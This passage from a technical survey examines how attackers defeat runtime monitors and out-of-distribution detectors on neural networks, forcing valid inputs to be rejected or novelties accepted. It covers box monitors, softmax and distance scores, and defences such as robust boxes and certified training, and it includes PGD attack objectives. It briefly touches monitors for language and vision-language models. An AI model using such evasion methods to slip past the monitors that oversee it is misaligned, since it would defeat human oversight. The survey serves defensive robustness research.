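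The third attack combines the other techniques. *Security of Abstraction Based Novelty Detection in Deep Learning* (Hajj Ibrahim, 2021), a master's thesis that Nassar supervised, calls it "passing an adversarial sample as valid". The attacker first changes the predicted class with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once by the full budget, in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If the monitor rejects the result, the attacker uses it as the starting point for the attack from invalid to valid. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar report that, with the L1 distance and SHGO, this succeeded on all 300 digits they tried.

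The 100% figure needs a caveat because they had to drop the requirement that the final prediction differ from the prediction for the original digit. Without another constraint to keep the prediction wrong, SHGO could have satisfied the monitor by turning some images back into correctly recognised digits, which would not count as attacks. The constraint used in the attack from invalid to valid preserves the class of the starting image and would have prevented this, but their description doesn't make clear whether they kept it.

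### Later tests on digits, photographs and road signs

Later benchmarks give some independent support for the result on ordinary adversarial images. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) presented a tool that tunes and compares monitors, and tested the box monitor, among others, on MNIST. They tuned each monitor to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of valid digits. The table compares the box monitor with an OOD detector that uses the network's raw outputs (Energy) and a monitor that bases each neuron's interval on its average and spread (Gaussian).

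| Monitor | Valid digits rejected | FGSM images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 9% | 16% |
| Energy | 3% | 63% |
| Gaussian | 29% | 76% |

The box monitor let 84% of the FGSM images through. Azeem and colleagues count every altered image as one to catch, even if the network still classifies it correctly, so not all of the 84% are dangerous. For forced rejections, the relevant figure is the increase in the monitor's rejection rate, which was only seven percentage points, from 9% on unaltered images to 16% on FGSM images. This shows that an attack on the classifier is a poor way to force a rejection, but not what an attack aimed at the walls of the box would achieve. Digits with random noise were rejected about 9% of the time, almost the same rate as unaltered ones.

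The box monitor behaved very differently on other images. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, again with FGSM. It rejected at least 84% of the photographs and essentially all of the traffic signs, altered or not, which left few valid inputs for an attacker to get rejected. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the neuron values to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, which may explain part of the contrast with the digits, and their rejection rates varied widely between tests. A forced rejection is only meaningful if the monitor usually accepts valid inputs, and success on MNIST doesn't guarantee that it will do so on other images.

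Both benchmarks used an attack aimed at the classifier. No later study appears to have repeated the valid-to-invalid attack on a box monitor, with or without gradients, so the evidence for it still comes from the 2021 experiments on digits.

### The autoencoder defence

The journal version of the study, *On the security of deep learning novelty detection* (2022), adds "a plausible defense mechanism" based on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Because it learns from normal data, it tends to reproduce familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. Hajj Ibrahim lists denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct clean images from deliberately corrupted copies, among the thesis's keywords.

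An autoencoder can help or harm a user whom an attacker is trying to lock out, depending on how the designer uses it. It can clean each image before the classifier and monitor process it. If this removes the attacker's change, the neuron values return to the box and the system admits the user. Alternatively, the system can compare each image with its reconstruction and reject the image if the two differ too much. This may stop an impostor, but it also gives the attacker another way to get a valid user rejected.

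Cleaning can itself cause a box monitor to reject valid images. A reconstruction is never quite identical to its original, so cleaning shifts the neuron values a little even when nobody has tampered with the image, which can move them outside a tight box. To avoid these false rejections, the designer would have to build the boxes from cleaned training images.

Neither use of the autoencoder stops an attacker who knows about it. If $A(x)$ is the cleaned image, the attacker keeps the objective and replaces the constraints with $\mathrm{monitor}(A(x), c) = 0$ and $\mathrm{predict}(A(x)) = c$. SHGO can still be applied because it needs only the final outputs. A convincing test of the defence would therefore rerun the attack on the whole system, including the autoencoder. Images made before the autoencoder was added can show only that it stops an attacker who is unaware of it.

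Such a test would probably find weaknesses. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) studied detectors that learn a single class, most of which use an autoencoder to compute a novelty score. They found that these detectors were susceptible to adversarial examples and that the usual defences for classifiers did little to help. Their result applies most directly to the second use, in which the reconstruction is used to decide whether to reject an input. An autoencoder that only cleans images is a different design, but it is also a neural network, so an attacker can search for inputs it handles badly.

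## A box monitor widened to tolerate small changes

A designer can widen the monitor's box so that small changes no longer push a valid input outside it, instead of using an autoencoder to try to remove an attacker's changes before they reach the monitor. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Chih-Hong Cheng works out how far each wall of the box has to move.

Cheng was trying to reduce false alarms and did not have an attacker in mind. On a laboratory race track, a network turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle, and a monitor checked the network. The monitor raised false alarms partly because the lighting changed slightly over the day. Using extra validation images to enlarge the monitor's boxes did not solve the problem. Cheng gives 1% as an example of a false alarm rate too high for autonomous driving.

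### Worst-case intervals in place of single values

An ordinary box encloses the neuron values that the training inputs produce. Cheng's box encloses every value those neurons could take if each training input changed slightly. The designer chooses Δ, the largest change to any one pixel, and then builds the box in three steps:

1. For each training input, replace every pixel by an interval that runs from Δ below its value to Δ above it.
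2. Pass these intervals through the network, layer by layer. The result is an interval for each watched neuron that is certain to contain every value it can take.
3. For each neuron, use the lowest and highest ends of its intervals, across all training inputs, as the walls of the box.

The second step can use interval bound propagation. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, state the rule in terms of the centres $c$ and radii $r$ of the intervals. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns them into

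$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix without its minus signs. Removing the signs produces the worst case, in which every input to the layer moves in the direction that pushes the neuron the same way. ReLU is simpler: the designer applies it to both ends of the interval.

By Cheng's lemma, if the monitor warns about an input, no training input lies within Δ of it. An attacker who starts from a training image and changes no pixel by more than Δ therefore cannot trigger a warning. This is because the altered image's neuron values lie inside the intervals from step 2, and the box contains all these intervals. The run-time check is the same as for an ordinary box, so the extra computation happens only once, during construction.

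Cheng applies the same idea to the older monitor that records whether each neuron is on or off. If a neuron's interval contains the switching point, the new monitor stores "don't care" and accepts either state. Each "don't care" doubles the number of patterns a training input contributes, so ten of them turn one pattern into 1,024.

### The widened toy box

In the toy network, a change of 0.034 to each coordinate was enough to get the valid input (0.7, 0.15) rejected. With Δ = 0.034, the rule above gives a radius of 1.0 × 0.034 = 0.034 for the first neuron and 0.9 × 0.034 = 0.0306 for the second. The five training inputs of class A then produce these intervals after ReLU:

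| Training input | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0 to 0.054 | 0.2994 to 0.3606 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.006 to 0.074 | 0.2694 to 0.3306 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0.2394 to 0.3006 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 0.2694 to 0.3306 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0 to 0.014 | 0.3594 to 0.4206 |

The box grows from [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] to about [0, 0.074] × [0.239, 0.421]. The attacked input gave the neurons the values 0 and 0.2694, which are now inside the box, so the monitor accepts it. To get (0.7, 0.15) rejected again, the attacker has to lower both coordinates by slightly more than 0.067, about twice as much as before.

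The wider box can also accept more novel inputs, because its area is about 2.8 times that of the original. The rejected input (0.1, 0.1) needed a change of 0.433 to fall inside the original box, but only 0.309 to fall inside the wider one.

The volume grows much faster with more neurons. If each of 40 intervals becomes 10% longer, the volume of the box rises by a factor of 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45. Novelties may not occupy much of the added space, so engineers have to test the monitor to find out how many more it would miss. Those who use the box for formal verification also have more to prove, because they must show that the network's output is safe for every value in the larger box.

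### Fewer false alarms on the race track

On the race track, Cheng's best ordinary monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.62%. The robust version cut this by about 80%, to 0.125%. Cheng also staged scenes missing from the training data, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. The robust monitor detected these at roughly the same rate as the ordinary one.

The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues gives the realistic example of a driving system that processes ten images a second. At that speed, a rate of 0.62% means a false alarm every 16 seconds on average, and 0.125% means one every 80 seconds. The lower rate is a large improvement, but a car that braked at every warning would still be hard to use.

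It is hard to tell how far the result generalises because Cheng does not give the number of test images, the value of Δ or the layer at which the changes entered. The two rates would fit a fall from five false alarms to one among 800 images, which would be weak evidence, or from fifty to ten among 8,000, which would be much stronger.

Some of Cheng's monitors produced no false alarms but rarely issued any warnings. Such a monitor would protect users from forced rejections by accepting almost every input. Judging a monitor therefore requires its detection rate as well as its false alarm rate.

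The variation on the track was also natural, rather than chosen to move a neuron as far as possible. The lemma covers both natural and adversarial changes within its limits, but the 80% reduction was measured only for natural ones. No study appears to have tested a robust box monitor against an attacker.

### Users do not present training images

The lemma covers inputs close to a training image, but a user at a door presents a new picture. If that picture differs from some training image by at most $r$ at every pixel, and $r$ is smaller than Δ, the lemma guarantees that the monitor tolerates a further change of up to Δ − $r$ at each pixel. It gives no guarantee for a picture that is not this close to any training image.

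Most new pictures are probably too far from the originals for the guarantee to cover them. With Δ = 8/255, it covers a copy of a photograph made 5 brightness levels lighter throughout. But moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the side may change some pixels along its edge by up to 255 levels, which puts the shifted digit far outside the original's neighbourhood. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) makes the same point about robustness proofs in general, which mostly cover "a tiny convex region" around a reference input.

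A new input can still benefit from the widening. The toy input (0.7, 0.15) is 0.05 from the nearest training input, so the lemma doesn't cover it, but the wider box tolerates a change of 0.067. In this network, every input that the old box accepted now tolerates a change of 0.034, because there is only one layer of weights and its worst-case radius is the same for all inputs. In deeper networks the radius varies between inputs, so the widening doesn't guarantee this protection for every input that the old box accepted.

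Inputs in the added margin have less protection even in the toy network. The input (0.65, 0.1) gives neuron values of 0 and 0.255, which the old box rejects and the new one accepts. An attacker can get it rejected again by lowering both coordinates by 0.018. Widening the box moves its walls, but some valid inputs will still lie close to them.

A designer could measure this protection on new valid images. If the worst-case intervals around an image fit inside the box, no change within the chosen budget can move its values out. The share of images that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the share that are protected. Running PGD on the rest would find some that an attacker can get rejected, and the status of the others would remain unknown.

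Cheng builds a single box from all the training data, whereas Henzinger and colleagues build separate boxes for each class and compare an input only with those of its predicted class. If a change smaller than Δ altered the prediction, their monitor would check the neuron values against the wrong class's boxes and might reject the input. To rule out every forced rejection near a training image, the designer of such a monitor would also have to prove that the predicted class cannot change there.

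### Interval bounds loosen with depth

Interval bound propagation always gives a box large enough for the lemma, but the box can be far larger than necessary because the method treats the values in a layer as if they could vary independently, even when they depend on the same pixels. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two expressions, $1 + x + 2y$ and $1 - x - 2y + z$, where each variable lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is $2 + z$, which ranges from 1 to 3. Interval arithmetic bounds the two expressions separately and then adds the bounds, which gives −5 to 9, a range seven times as wide.

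The excess width compounds from layer to layer. Krukowski and colleagues analyse layers that only rotate their input. With 100 neurons per layer, their formula implies that the intervals become about eight times wider at each layer, so they are about 500 times wider after three layers. The tightest box around the true values is only about eight times wider than the original box, regardless of the number of layers.

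Mao and colleagues measured the effect on four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They define "tightness" as the width of the narrowest correct interval divided by the width that interval propagation gives, so 1 is perfect. The table compares their results for different training methods at a perturbation budget of 2/255. PGD training uses images altered by PGD, IBP training keeps the propagated intervals narrow, and SABR keeps them narrow for only part of the permitted range.

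| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means the intervals are about 1,000 times wider than necessary. In an earlier example, a change of 8 brightness levels could move a neuron by 0.49. With bounds this loose, the designer would move that neuron's wall by 490, and the monitor would probably never warn about that neuron. This may explain why some of Cheng's monitors gave almost no warnings, though Cheng does not give a cause. Mao and colleagues measured tightness at the network's output, which is close to the layers that box monitors usually watch.

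Training for narrow intervals reduces the problem but lowers accuracy, by 18 percentage points in the most extreme case in the table. A less accurate recognition system makes more mistakes about ordinary users, which could easily outweigh the benefit of the robust monitor.

Cheng's construction also lets the designer introduce the changes at a later layer, so the intervals pass through fewer layers and stay narrower. But Δ then limits the change in that layer's neuron values, not in the pixels. An attacker might move those values by more than Δ with a change to the image that nobody can see, and then the lemma would not apply.

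Tighter bounds would avoid this compromise. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which keeps each value as a formula in the original variables and computes its range only at the end. It is exact for linear layers, and for ReLU it uses a linear approximation plus an interval for the error. They did not apply it to monitors, but Cheng's proof works with any bounds guaranteed to contain the true values. A designer could therefore use affine arithmetic in step 2 to get a smaller box with the same guarantee, though each training image would take more computation.

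### Enlarging a box without a guarantee

The simpler alternative is to enlarge the box by a chosen amount. Henzinger and colleagues lengthen every interval by the same percentage, while the box monitor in Cheng and colleagues' tutorial extends both ends of each interval by the same small constant. Neither method accounts for how much a small change to the image could change each neuron's value.

Enlarging the toy box's intervals by 9%, the amount that removed every false warning in one of Henzinger and colleagues' MNIST tests, raises the first neuron's upper bound only from 0.04 to 0.0418. An attacker can still get the training input (0.6, 0.2) rejected by lowering the first coordinate and raising the second by 0.002 each. The first neuron's interval is so short that the designer would have to enlarge both intervals by 170% to tolerate a change of 0.034 around every training input. The reachable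 area would then be five times that of the original box, compared with 2.8 times for Cheng's method.

Later box monitors set the amount of enlargement using results on unaltered inputs. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) monitors a network that finds objects in street scenes. It enlarges its boxes to take in the nearest valid detections outside them, until the monitor accepts 95% of all valid detections. The last detection included lies on a wall of its enlarged box, so a tiny change can push it out unless another box contains the new values. The 95% target fixes the rate of ordinary false rejections, but not the number an attacker could force.

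For the language-model monitor LoRA-BAM, Wu and colleagues enlarge each box in proportion to the spread of the values in its cluster. This follows the natural variation in the data more closely than a fixed percentage does, but in their tests the widest boxes still let through many of the law questions described earlier. They also train the language model to produce similar internal values for reworded versions of a question, which reduces the need for a wide box. That helps with the kinds of rewording used in training, but it does not limit the effect of a deliberately chosen change.

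## Forcing errors in detectors that score confidence or distance

An OOD detector's score changes gradually with the input, unlike a box monitor's verdict. An attacker with full access to the network can therefore run PGD directly on the score and check after each step how close the image is to the threshold.

### Two scores and the regions they accept

The softmax detector scores an input by its largest softmax probability. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts an input whose raw outputs are 5, 1 and 0, because the first class has a probability of 98%. The score depends on how far the top class's raw output exceeds the others, and this lead has no upper limit. The accepted region therefore extends without limit in the direction of each class.

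The Mahalanobis detector, called the distance detector below, works with the values $z$ in a layer near the network's output. The designer computes the mean $\mu_k$ of these values for each class $k$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the values vary around their class means and how they vary together. The squared distance from an input to class $k$ is

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

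and the detector accepts the input if the distance to the nearest class mean is below a threshold.

Dividing by the covariance makes a shift increase the distance more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), and two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 1 and 0.04. An input at (0.6, 0.2) has a squared distance of 0.36/1 + 0.04/0.04 = 1.36. With a threshold of 9, the accepted region is an ellipse that extends 3 units from the mean along the first neuron's axis but only 0.6 along the second's. An attacker can get this input rejected by raising the second value by 0.39, but would have to raise the first by 2.23 to get the same result.

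With more neurons, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. All classes share the covariance matrix, so their ellipsoids have the same size and shape. The detector does not use the predicted class, so it still accepts an input that an attack pushes out of one ellipsoid and into another.

Fort (2022) showed in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* how far a tiny change can move this score. On a large network with an AUROC of 98%, the attack raised the distance of a picture of a crab, a known class, from about 1,000, typical of valid inputs, to about 2,800, typical of novelties. Fort also lowered the distance of a picture of an aeroplane, a novelty in this test, from about 2,800 to about 600.

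### Towards uniform, or towards certainty

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked both kinds of detector. Others had perturbed novel inputs to get them accepted, but Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to consider perturbed valid inputs. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed attacks to get valid inputs rejected and novel ones accepted by networks that estimate how uncertain their own class probabilities are.

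The attack on the softmax detector is PGD with a different quantity for each kind of input. Let $F_i$ be the share of class $i$ and $K$ the number of classes. The attacker lowers

$$\ell_{\text{valid}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log F_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell_{\text{novelty}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}F_i\log F_i$$

The first quantity is smallest when all classes have equal probability, so lowering it pushes the output for a valid input towards uniform. The second quantity, the entropy of the output, is zero when one class has all the probability, so lowering it pushes the output for a novel input towards certainty.

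For a valid input with raw outputs 5, 1 and 0, $\ell_{\text{valid}}$ is 3.02, and its lowest possible value is $\log 3$, or 1.10. The derivative of $\ell_{\text{valid}}$ with respect to each raw output is $F_i - 1/K$, which is 0.64 for the first class and about −0.32 for each of the others. To reduce $\ell_{\text{valid}}$, the attacker looks for pixel changes that lower the first output and raise the other two. For a novelty with raw outputs 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83, and the attacker tries to lower it toward zero by increasing the gap between the leading class's output and the others.

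Chen and colleagues' distance detector combines the distances from several layers into one estimated probability that the input is valid. The attacker lowers this probability to get a valid input rejected and raises it to get a novel input accepted, so the two attacks differ only in direction.

Unlike Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar, Chen and colleagues do not require the predicted class to stay the same. A change of class can make the attack fail, because if the new class's score rises far above the rest, the softmax detector accepts the input again, with the wrong label.

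### The rejected stop sign

Chen and colleagues show why false rejections matter with the example of a vehicle that reads road signs. If an attacker gets a mailbox accepted, the classifier may take it for a stop sign and trigger the wrong action. An attacker can also keep the vehicle from stopping at a real stop sign by getting the sign rejected.

How safe a rejection is therefore depends on what the system does next. A vehicle that slows down and alerts the driver may lose some time, while one that carries on as if there were no sign may enter the junction.

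*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) includes the loss from rejection in its measure of robustness. An attacker can cause a loss by getting an input misclassified or rejected, and the loss for a rejection depends on how far the altered input is from the original. A designer can therefore assign a high loss to rejecting a valid input after a tiny change and a lower loss after a large one.

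Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar puzzled over whether a monitor should reject inputs that lie so close to valid ones. Kopetzki and colleagues argue that it should not, since a person would not notice the change and would give the same answer. Chen and colleagues agree, and classify a slightly altered valid image as valid.

Even so, false acceptance gets more attention. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an "underconfidence attack", which makes all predictions look unreliable until operators disregard the system's output. Its experiments cover only the opposite attack because that attack, like ordinary evasion attacks, violates the system's integrity.

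### Attacking one side at a time

In early experiments, Chen and colleagues used ten PGD steps with ε = 1/255, a change of one brightness level, to reduce the softmax detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 10.3%. The distance detector's AUROC fell from 88.5% to 32.5%. The same attack did less damage on German traffic signs, where the softmax detector's AUROC fell from 98.5% to 73.3%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, partly because Chen and colleagues altered the valid inputs and the novel ones at the same time. The two groups' scores moved past each other, so the fall in AUROC does not show how much of the damage came from false rejections.

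In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) ran each attack separately, which they consider more reasonable in practice, and raised the budget to 8/255. The table shows their AUROC figures for a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them together. Each figure is an average over several collections of novelties. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes respectively.

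| Score | Known classes | Budget | No attack | Only valid inputs altered | Only novelties altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 |
| Softmax | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.879 | 0.269 | 0.129 |
| Softmax | TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 0.924 | 0.229 | 0.040 |
| Distance | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 |
| Distance | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.951 | 0.053 | 0.279 |
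| Distance | TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 0.954 | 0.198 | 0.208 |

With the softmax score, altering the novelties was more effective on all three collections. With the distance score, altering the valid inputs was more effective on the two CIFAR collections, but the two attacks were almost equally effective on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet test also used 100 PGD steps instead of ten and half the budget, so it isn't clear whether the images or the settings explain the smaller difference.

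When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered both the valid and the out-of-distribution images on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell to 0.002 for the softmax score and 0.000 for the distance score. An attacker who can alter only a user's picture would not lower the softmax AUROC nearly that far, so results like Chen and colleagues' overstate how much such an attacker can disrupt the ranking.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) gives more recent figures for undefended detectors, using a smaller network, ResNet-18, and 40 PGD steps. Its "PGD-min" attack lowers the scores of valid inputs so that they are rejected, and its "PGD-max" attack raises the scores of novelties so that they are accepted. The next table gives the AUROC at 8/255. The energy score combines all the raw outputs, and fDBD estimates how far an input is from the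 boundaries between classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, valid inputs lowered | CIFAR-10, novelties raised | CIFAR-100, valid inputs lowered | CIFAR-100, novelties raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 27.9% | 3.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| Energy | 20.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| fDBD | 35.5% | 17.9% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

In the softmax rows, as in the vision transformer results, raising the scores of novel inputs disrupts the ranking more than the other attack does. But on CIFAR-100 the energy score shows a slight difference in the other direction, and fDBD shows none. These differences matter little, because the AUROC figures are so low that either attack puts nearly every altered input on the wrong side of most unaltered ones.

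### Why the easier error depends on the score

The distance detector accepts inputs inside an ellipsoid around each class mean. A valid input can leave its ellipsoid in any direction, so the attacker can choose the direction in which the distance grows fastest. To be accepted, a novel input must move towards a particular class mean, and every neuron whose value is far from that mean adds to the distance. The same asymmetry between leaving and entering exists for a box, but it is more abrupt.

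One way to check this explanation is to use the relative Mahalanobis distance, which takes the ordinary distance score and subtracts the input's distance from the centre of the whole training set. If an attacker pushes a valid input away from all the training data, both distances grow, and the subtraction cancels part of the effect. On CIFAR-10 with valid inputs altered, the vision transformer's AUROC was 0.427 with the relative distance and 0.136 with the ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.365 and 0.053. On TinyImageNet, however, the relative distance made almost no difference.

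The relative distance can also help against false acceptance. Fort altered only novel inputs, with a budget of 1/255, and found that the AUROC fell to 72% for the relative distance, 41% for the ordinary distance and 27% for softmax. All three had started at 94% or higher.

The softmax score has the opposite geometry, with a narrower region for rejection than for acceptance. An attacker can get a novelty accepted by giving any one class a large enough lead, and cannot overshoot by increasing that lead. To get a valid input rejected, the attacker has to move it to where no class leads by much. Bringing one rival level with the top class still leaves a score of about 0.5. To rank below a novelty that scores 0.3, the valid input needs at least four classes with substantial shares of the probability.

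In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested a related prediction by Dietterich and Guyer, who thought an attacker could very easily hide a novelty by raising the raw output of at least one class, and might also be able to cause false alarms by lowering enough outputs. The test used the largest raw output as the score. To lower this score, the attacker has to lower every high output, because otherwise the second-largest output becomes the largest.

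They attacked a published network trained on 20 TinyImageNet classes and used the other 180 as novelties. Without an attack, the AUROC was 0.83. An iterative search with a budget of about 18 brightness levels reduced it to 0.01 by raising the novelties' scores and to 0.06 by lowering the valid inputs' scores. Raising scores was easier, as predicted, but at this budget either attack reversed the ranking almost completely.

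*Calibration Attacks* (2024) seems to contradict this. Starting from images with a confidence of about 80% or 90%, the attacker needed notably fewer queries to lower the confidence by 10% than to raise it by 10%. Part of this gap arises because the softmax function compresses large differences between raw outputs, so the same change in confidence can require different changes in those outputs. Measured in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, going from 80% down to 70% takes a shift of 0.54, while going up to 90% takes 0.81.

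The comparison also shows that which error is easier to force depends on the attacker's goal. Lowering a valid input's score by a few points is a different task from lowering it below the scores of most novelties. AUROC measures the second task, but the first is the one that affects a user seeking access.

### What AUROC hides

A deployed detector has one threshold, which the designer usually sets on unaltered data. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* recommends AUROC because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the field for paying so little attention to the threshold, and proposes a measure that penalises detectors whose scores for valid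 inputs and novelties lie close together.

An attack can make a detector useless without changing its AUROC. In the earlier example, valid inputs scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and novelties scored 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Halving all six scores leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.89. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector now rejects all three valid inputs instead of one.

Enevoldsen and colleagues observed something similar with real images. When they raised the scores of all images, both valid and novel, the AUROC stayed fairly stable even though the median score rose above the 99th percentile of the original scores. A detector with a fixed threshold would have accepted most of the novel images.

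For the softmax score, AUROC can also make forced rejections look harder to cause than they are. Suppose the valid input again has raw outputs 5, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 0.9. If the attacker raises only the second output, from 1 to 2.8, the first class's share falls from 98% to 89%, and the detector rejects the input. The first class still leads by a wide margin, and the input may still rank above most novelties, in which case the attack would hardly change the AUROC even though it locks the user out.

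The other common measure is the share of novelties accepted when the threshold is set to pass 95% of valid inputs. It works well for forced acceptances because altering only the novelties leaves the threshold unchanged, so the measured share is what would occur in use. By this measure, Stoica and colleagues' softmax detector on CIFAR-10 accepted 92.6% of altered novelties at 2/255 and 99.3% at 4/255.

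When an attack alters only valid inputs, the same measure gives the share of novelties an operator would have to let in to keep accepting 95% of those inputs. In the tests by Stoica and colleagues, this share rises from 74.2% at 2/255 to 99.5% at 8/255, because the calculation lowers the threshold until 95% of the altered valid inputs pass again. At a fixed threshold it would stay the same, since the novelties are unaltered. The measure therefore doesn't show how many valid users the attack would turn away if the operator left the threshold alone.

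### How many valid inputs a fixed threshold rejects

Papers rarely report the share of valid inputs rejected at the original threshold. Chen and colleagues report it for images altered to fool the classifier, with a budget of 1/255. At the threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs, the softmax detector rejected 10.8% of these images on CIFAR-10 and only 0.06% on CIFAR-100. The distance detector rejected 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and 4.3% on CIFAR-100. An attack on the classifier can leave the network very confident in the wrong class, so it is a poor way to force rejections, as with box monitors.

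AUROC figures can sometimes give a minimum rejection rate for valid inputs altered to attack the detector itself. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's distance score had an AUROC of 0.995 without an attack and 0.136 when the valid inputs were altered. Suppose the designer sets the threshold to accept 95% of unaltered valid inputs.

1. Without an attack, a novelty outranks a valid input in 0.5% of all pairs.
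2. Every accepted novelty outranks every rejected valid input, and the rejected ones make up 5% of valid inputs. The detector can therefore accept at most 0.005/0.05 = 10% of novelties, and it rejects at least 90%.
3. Under attack, every valid input that still passes outranks all the rejected novelties. Altered valid inputs outrank novelties in only 13.6% of pairs, so at most 0.136/0.9, or about 15%, can still pass.

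The detector, which is almost perfect on unaltered images, must therefore reject at least about 85% of valid inputs, compared with 5% before the attack. At 4/255, where the AUROC was 0.260, the same reasoning gives at least 71%.

The same calculation for the softmax score gives a minimum of only 10%, because the detector could be accepting up to half of the novelties before the attack. The true figure could be anywhere between 10% and 100%. The softmax score's higher AUROC (0.448, against 0.136 for the distance score) therefore doesn't establish that a user is safer with it.

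Fixed-threshold results are easier to find for false acceptance. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested ODIN, Liang and colleagues' refinement of the softmax score, with the threshold set to accept 95% of valid inputs. ODIN accepted 97.4% of novel inputs altered by up to 16 brightness levels.

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and some systems pass on an answer only if an estimate of the model's confidence is high enough. Such a gate is meant to stop wrong answers rather than novel inputs, but it can make the same two errors, accepting what it should reject and rejecting what it should accept. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tried to cause both errors while holding the threshold fixed. They set the threshold so that the gate accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images, then altered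 the images by up to 8/255 without changing the text of the answers. In the worst case, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues report the effect on correct answers only indirectly. For one model and set of questions, the attack lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct from 74.4% to 18.2%. The test had about 500 correct and 500 wrong answers. Even if the gate accepted every wrong answer under attack, it accepted no more than 111 correct ones, so it rejected at least 78% of the correct answers. But by the same arithmetic, it had already rejected about 71% of them on unaltered images, so the attack may have raised the false rejection rate by as little as seven percentage points.

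## Detectors trained or smoothed to resist attack

A designer can make an OOD detector harder to attack by training its network on images altered by PGD, a method known as adversarial training. The designer can instead leave the network unchanged and smooth the score, for example by combining the scores of several noisy copies of the input. Either defence may make forced acceptances harder while doing little or nothing to prevent forced rejections.

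### Defences for novelties only

ATOM, a defence from 2021, trains the detector to resist changes to novelties but not changes to valid inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with 100 PGD steps at 8/255 and measured these AUROC figures:

| Known classes | No attack | Only valid inputs altered | Only novelties altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
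| CIFAR-100 | 0.925 | 0.089 | 0.728 | 0.085 |

On CIFAR-100, ATOM still ranked most inputs correctly when the attacker altered only novelties, but ranked nearly all of them incorrectly when the attacker altered only valid inputs. On CIFAR-10, each attack alone pushed its ranking below chance, and the attack on valid inputs pushed it much lower. By the same arithmetic as for the vision transformer, a threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images rejects at least 76% of valid inputs under this attack.

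Some detectors come with a proof instead of a test. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, presented GOOD, a training method that limits how confident a network can become anywhere near a novelty. It uses interval bound propagation, as Cheng's widened boxes do, to compute how far any class's raw output could lead any other's after a change within the budget. If no lead can exceed $d$, the largest softmax probability among $K$ classes is at most

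$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-d}}$$

and training pushes this limit down for a large collection of novelties. For a picture of a chimpanzee, a novelty for a network that knows the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the guaranteed limit was 22.7% for changes of up to 2.5 brightness levels. A lead of 0.97 in the formula gives the same limit.

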